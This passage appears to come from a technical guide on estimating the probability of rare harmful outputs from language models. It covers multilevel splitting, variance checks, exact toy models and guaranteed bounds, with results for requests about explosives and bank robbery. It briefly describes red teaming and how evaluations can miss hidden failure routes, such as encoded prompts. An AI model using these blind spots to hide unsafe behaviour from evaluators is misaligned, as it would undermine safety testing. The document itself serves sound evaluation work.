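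The skew can be far worse when there are several routes to the event. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a point moving at random over a landscape with two valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. The event, reaching the far valley before falling back into the near one, had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. They ran splitting four million times with 100 particles, using horizontal position as the guiding score. In about one run in 2,000, every successful path took the upper channel, and these runs gave an average estimate of 10⁻⁶. Runs that used only the lower channel averaged 10⁻¹⁰. The upper-channel runs supplied more than 80% of the overall average, but a tester with ten runs would have a 0.5% chance of including one. The other testers would get about a third of the true probability, and their results would agree fairly well.

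A second guiding score, distance from the starting valley, was much more accurate than horizontal position, even though 28% of its runs returned zero, compared with 3% for horizontal position. A low share of zeros therefore doesn't mean that a guiding score is good. In another landscape, four guiding scores performed about equally well when there was one route. With two routes, one of the four became much noisier although the probability was about the same, so the extra noise came from the second route rather than the rarity of the event.

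Language models can produce similar gaps. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* used two unbiased methods to estimate the probabilities of ten given paragraphs under GPT-2. After eight runs of each method were averaged, one method's estimate for the ten paragraphs combined was still about 110 times lower than the other's.

### Error bars from repeated runs

Particles from one run share ancestors, so the standard error has to come from independent repeated runs. It is the standard deviation of all the estimates, including zeros, divided by the square root of the number of runs. If 20 runs average 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard deviation of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the standard error is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for posterior inference and model selection* (2021) calls repeated runs the most reliable approach, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of runs.

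Some methods estimate the variance from a single run by grouping the final particles by their ancestor in the first population and measuring how much the groups differ. Du and Guyader (2019), in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that one such estimate works for a class of related algorithms. Their assumptions don't hold for adaptive multilevel splitting, although they expect the estimate to work there too. A tester most needs a warning when only a few distinct ancestors remain, but the estimate becomes inaccurate then, as *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) points out.

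For a fixed amount of computation, Bréhier and colleagues favour many runs with few particles, because the runs can be done in parallel. This is safe if each run gives an unbiased estimate. If the copies come from Markov chain moves that haven't mixed, averaging more runs will not remove the resulting bias.

### Checks that can expose a bad estimate

Direct sampling can still check a splitting estimate at milder thresholds. An evaluator can draw 100,000 ordinary responses, find a threshold that about 1,000 of them reach, and compare that share with the splitting estimate for the same threshold. The evaluator can then repeat the comparison at stricter thresholds until too few responses reach them. These comparisons can expose programming errors, wrong weights and mismatched decoding settings.

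Small discrepancies matter because they can grow as the event becomes rarer. Bréhier and colleagues used a random walk to test two versions of their program that mishandled ties. At a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which direct sampling had confirmed, the first version's estimate was half the true value and the second's was about 10% too low. When they reduced the noise in the walk so that the probability fell to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the first version's estimate was too low by a factor of 86 and the second's was half the true value.

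Comparing the estimate with direct sampling at a mild threshold cannot show whether the estimate misses a route to failure that matters only at strict thresholds. If encoded prompts make up 0.1% of the failures at the mild threshold, an estimate that leaves them out will still look correct there.

One check is to count the ancestors of the final particles that show the event. Each particle at the first checkpoint gets a number, which its copies inherit, and the count is how many different numbers remain among those final particles. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' runs, all 20 final particles came from two ancestors. With enough rounds of copying, the count always falls to one, according to *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017), so it helps to repeat the count from later checkpoints to see where the population lost its variety.

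A low count of distinct ancestors means that the estimate depends on a few early texts, but the count may understate the variety of the final texts if Markov chain moves have thoroughly changed the copies. Even with a high count, the sample may miss a route to the behaviour. For example, hundreds of ancestors could all be fictional requests, with no encoded requests among them.

An estimate can be checked by repeating it with new seeds, a different population, and guiding scores that use different information, such as a harm classifier and the model's hidden states. Bréhier and colleagues recommend adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. In their rarest two-valley test, the intervals for three scores still did not overlap after six million runs. Overlap is weaker evidence that an estimate is right than a lack of overlap is that something is wrong, because wide intervals overlap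 easily and every score may miss the same route to the event. Changing only the seeds can reveal only the routes that the current guiding score sometimes finds.

It also helps to compare the median estimate at, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 particles. If the median keeps rising, the smaller runs are probably missing part of the event. Testers can also compare the failures themselves. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the choice of guiding score had its most striking effect on how long the successful paths took. For text, a tester could compare the lengths of the harmful responses, or how many begin with a refusal.

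**Starting from known failures.** Red teaming, where people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can supply failures that splitting missed. For whole prompts, an evaluator can start a Markov chain at a known failure and gradually lower the level until the chain reaches the kinds of prompt that splitting found. If the chain reaches them only at a very low level, splitting could easily have lost the prompts around the known failure on the way up. The known failure must also be reasonably likely under the prompt distribution. An optimised string of nonsense, for example, may be so improbable that missing it barely affects the estimate.

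For responses to a fixed prompt, a known failure can show that an estimate is too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the failure's first 20 tokens gives the probability of that prefix, and sampling 1,000 continuations from the unmodified model shows how often the event follows. If the prefix has probability 10⁻⁵ and a fifth of the continuations show the event, that prefix alone contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the event's probability, so a splitting estimate of 10⁻⁷ must be too low. This test cannot find kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

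An estimate can be checked against one from a different estimator. If splitting and importance sampling disagree, one can calculate the importance weight, p/q, of each failure that splitting found. Weights far above those in the importance sampling run suggest that the proposal samples that kind of failure too rarely. Agreement is useful only if the methods have different weaknesses. For example, importance sampling and extrapolation would both have missed the dangerous stories in the earlier example.

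### Small models with exact answers

A tester can also run the program on a text model so simple that the event's probability can be calculated exactly. One such model writes only the letters a and b. The first letter, and any letter after an a, is b with probability 0.01. A letter after a b is b with probability 0.1. The event is three b's in a row within four letters.

Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the end of the text. Let V_r(s) be the probability of the event with r letters left to write, when the text currently ends in s b's. With no letters left, it is zero unless the event has already occurred. Otherwise,

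V_r(0) = 0.99 V_{r−1}(0) + 0.01 V_{r−1}(1)

V_r(1) = 0.9 V_{r−1}(0) + 0.1 V_{r−1}(2)

V_r(2) = 0.9 V_{r−1}(0) + 0.1.

| Letters left | Text ends in no b | Text ends in one b | Text ends in two b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.000199 | not needed | not needed |

The probability is 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the two ways the event can happen confirms this. The text either starts with bbb, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, or is abbb, with probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁴. The same method gives about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ for ten b's in a row within 200 letters, using only about 2,000 small calculations.

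The table contains exact prefix values, so a tester can see how splitting performs with a perfect guide and with a deliberately poor one. The tester can also repeat the whole procedure many times and check that about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals contain the true answer.

A tester can add a hidden route to the event by letting the first letter also be c with probability 10⁻⁴ and also counting any text that starts with c as the event, while the guide still looks only for b's. The true probability is now about 3 × 10⁻⁴. With 1,000 particles, nine runs in ten will contain no c, and their estimates will centre on 2 × 10⁻⁴. The tester can then see which of the checks above detect the missed route.

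*Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* used a larger test of this kind. Its bigram model predicts each byte of text from the one before it. The paper combined this model with rules for dividing text into words, which gives a finite set of states. It then calculated exact probabilities by adding up the weights of all possible paths. If T contains the probabilities of moving between states and f the probabilities of stopping in each, the total weight β of all continuations from each state satisfies

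β = f + Tβ, so β = (I − T)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix. This covers texts of any length. It doesn't work for a neural language model, whose next-token probabilities depend on the entire preceding text.

Comparing the estimates with the exact answers showed a large difference between unbiased methods. On the ten paragraphs, two methods that resample with replacement had relative errors near 100% even with thousands of particles, which is no better than always estimating zero. The errors of two methods that sample without replacement fell to 17% and 21%.

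Passing such a test shows that the program is correct, but a guide that works on a bigram model may still be poor on a large one. Single-token events help to check the guide on the real model, because they have accurate reference values there.

### Guaranteed bounds

When independent samples contain few events or none, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives limits on the probability that hold for any sample size. If x of n samples show the event, the 95% limits p_L and p_U solve

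P(x or more events | p_L) = 0.025 and P(x or fewer events | p_U) = 0.025.

Four events in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻³. With no events, the lower limit is zero. If the tester wants only an upper limit, it solves (1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p_U ≈ 3/n (the two-sided interval gives 3.7/n). A thousand responses without a failure therefore rule out probabilities above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't apply to the final particles of a splitting run, because they are not independent.

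Direct sampling cannot give a positive lower limit until it finds a failure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get one by searching the tree of possible responses to a fixed prompt. Each branch is a prefix. The program keeps a running total, starting at zero:

1. Pick the unfinished prefix with the highest priority, which combines its probability with how closely the model's activations match a "harmful" direction.
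2. Compute the probabilities of its possible next tokens.
3. If adding a token makes the text harmful, add that branch's whole probability to the total and stop exploring the branch.
4. Otherwise, keep the new prefix for later and return to step 1.

The program spends half its budget this way and the other half extending promising prefixes with their most likely tokens. The harmful branches don't overlap, so their total probability is a lower bound on p. The harmful direction comes from the activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and a bad direction makes the bound less useful but still valid.

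The table shows some results with a budget of 1,000 tokens, when the model samples only from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Direct sampling found no failures in any of these cases.

| Model and request | Temperature | Lower bound from search | Upper limit from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosive ingredients | 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
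| Llama-3.2-3B, explosive ingredients | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bank robbery | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bank robbery | 1.0 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens cover very few responses. A limit of 0.264 corresponds to 12 responses, and 0.052 to about 69. The search also takes more computation than its token budget suggests, since ranking the new prefixes requires computing activations for each of them.

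A lower bound can be far below the true probability, so it is a poor basis for comparisons. For the bank robbery request, the bound is about 70 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1.0. The model may be more dangerous at the lower temperature, or the search may have found more of the harmful branches there.

The guarantee also assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever comes next. This is true when the event is the appearance of a listed word, as in the explosives tests, but a judge might no longer classify the text as harmful if the response ends by retracting the advice. The bound applies only to the stated temperature and token limit, and it includes any false positives from the classifier. The guarantee also requires counting each branch only once. The published pseudocode for the second half of the budget doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a working program needs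 to add that step.

A splitting estimate comes with a weaker guarantee. As with *SCARCE*, an unbiased estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true probability. An average of 3 × 10⁻⁶ over all runs therefore gives a 95% lower limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The runs give no upper limit, because they may have missed a common kind of failure that the guide scores badly. If 10,000 direct samples contain no failures, they give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2,000 times the lower limit. The splitting estimate may be much closer to the truth than either limit, but only the checks above can support that claim.

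### What to report

An estimate is hard to interpret without the exact prompt or prompt distribution, the decoding settings and the maximum length. The event definition should include the classifier, its threshold and what is known about its false positives. The reported computation should include the calls to the judge and every token generated, including those used to choose a guide or train a proposal.

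Readers also need the result of every run, including zeros and failed runs, along with the average and its standard error. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* counts a failed run as zero and averages the estimates before taking a logarithm. If nine runs give 10⁻⁸ and one gives 10⁻⁵, their average is about 10⁻⁶, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is fifty times lower.

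If a reference value is used to support the result, the report should include the number of events behind that value. In the main Weighted Ensemble test, the reference value was based on only about 13 events. A comparison of methods should also specify the loss function, because the ranking can change with how heavily underestimates are penalized, as it did under the Shifted-Power Bregman loss.
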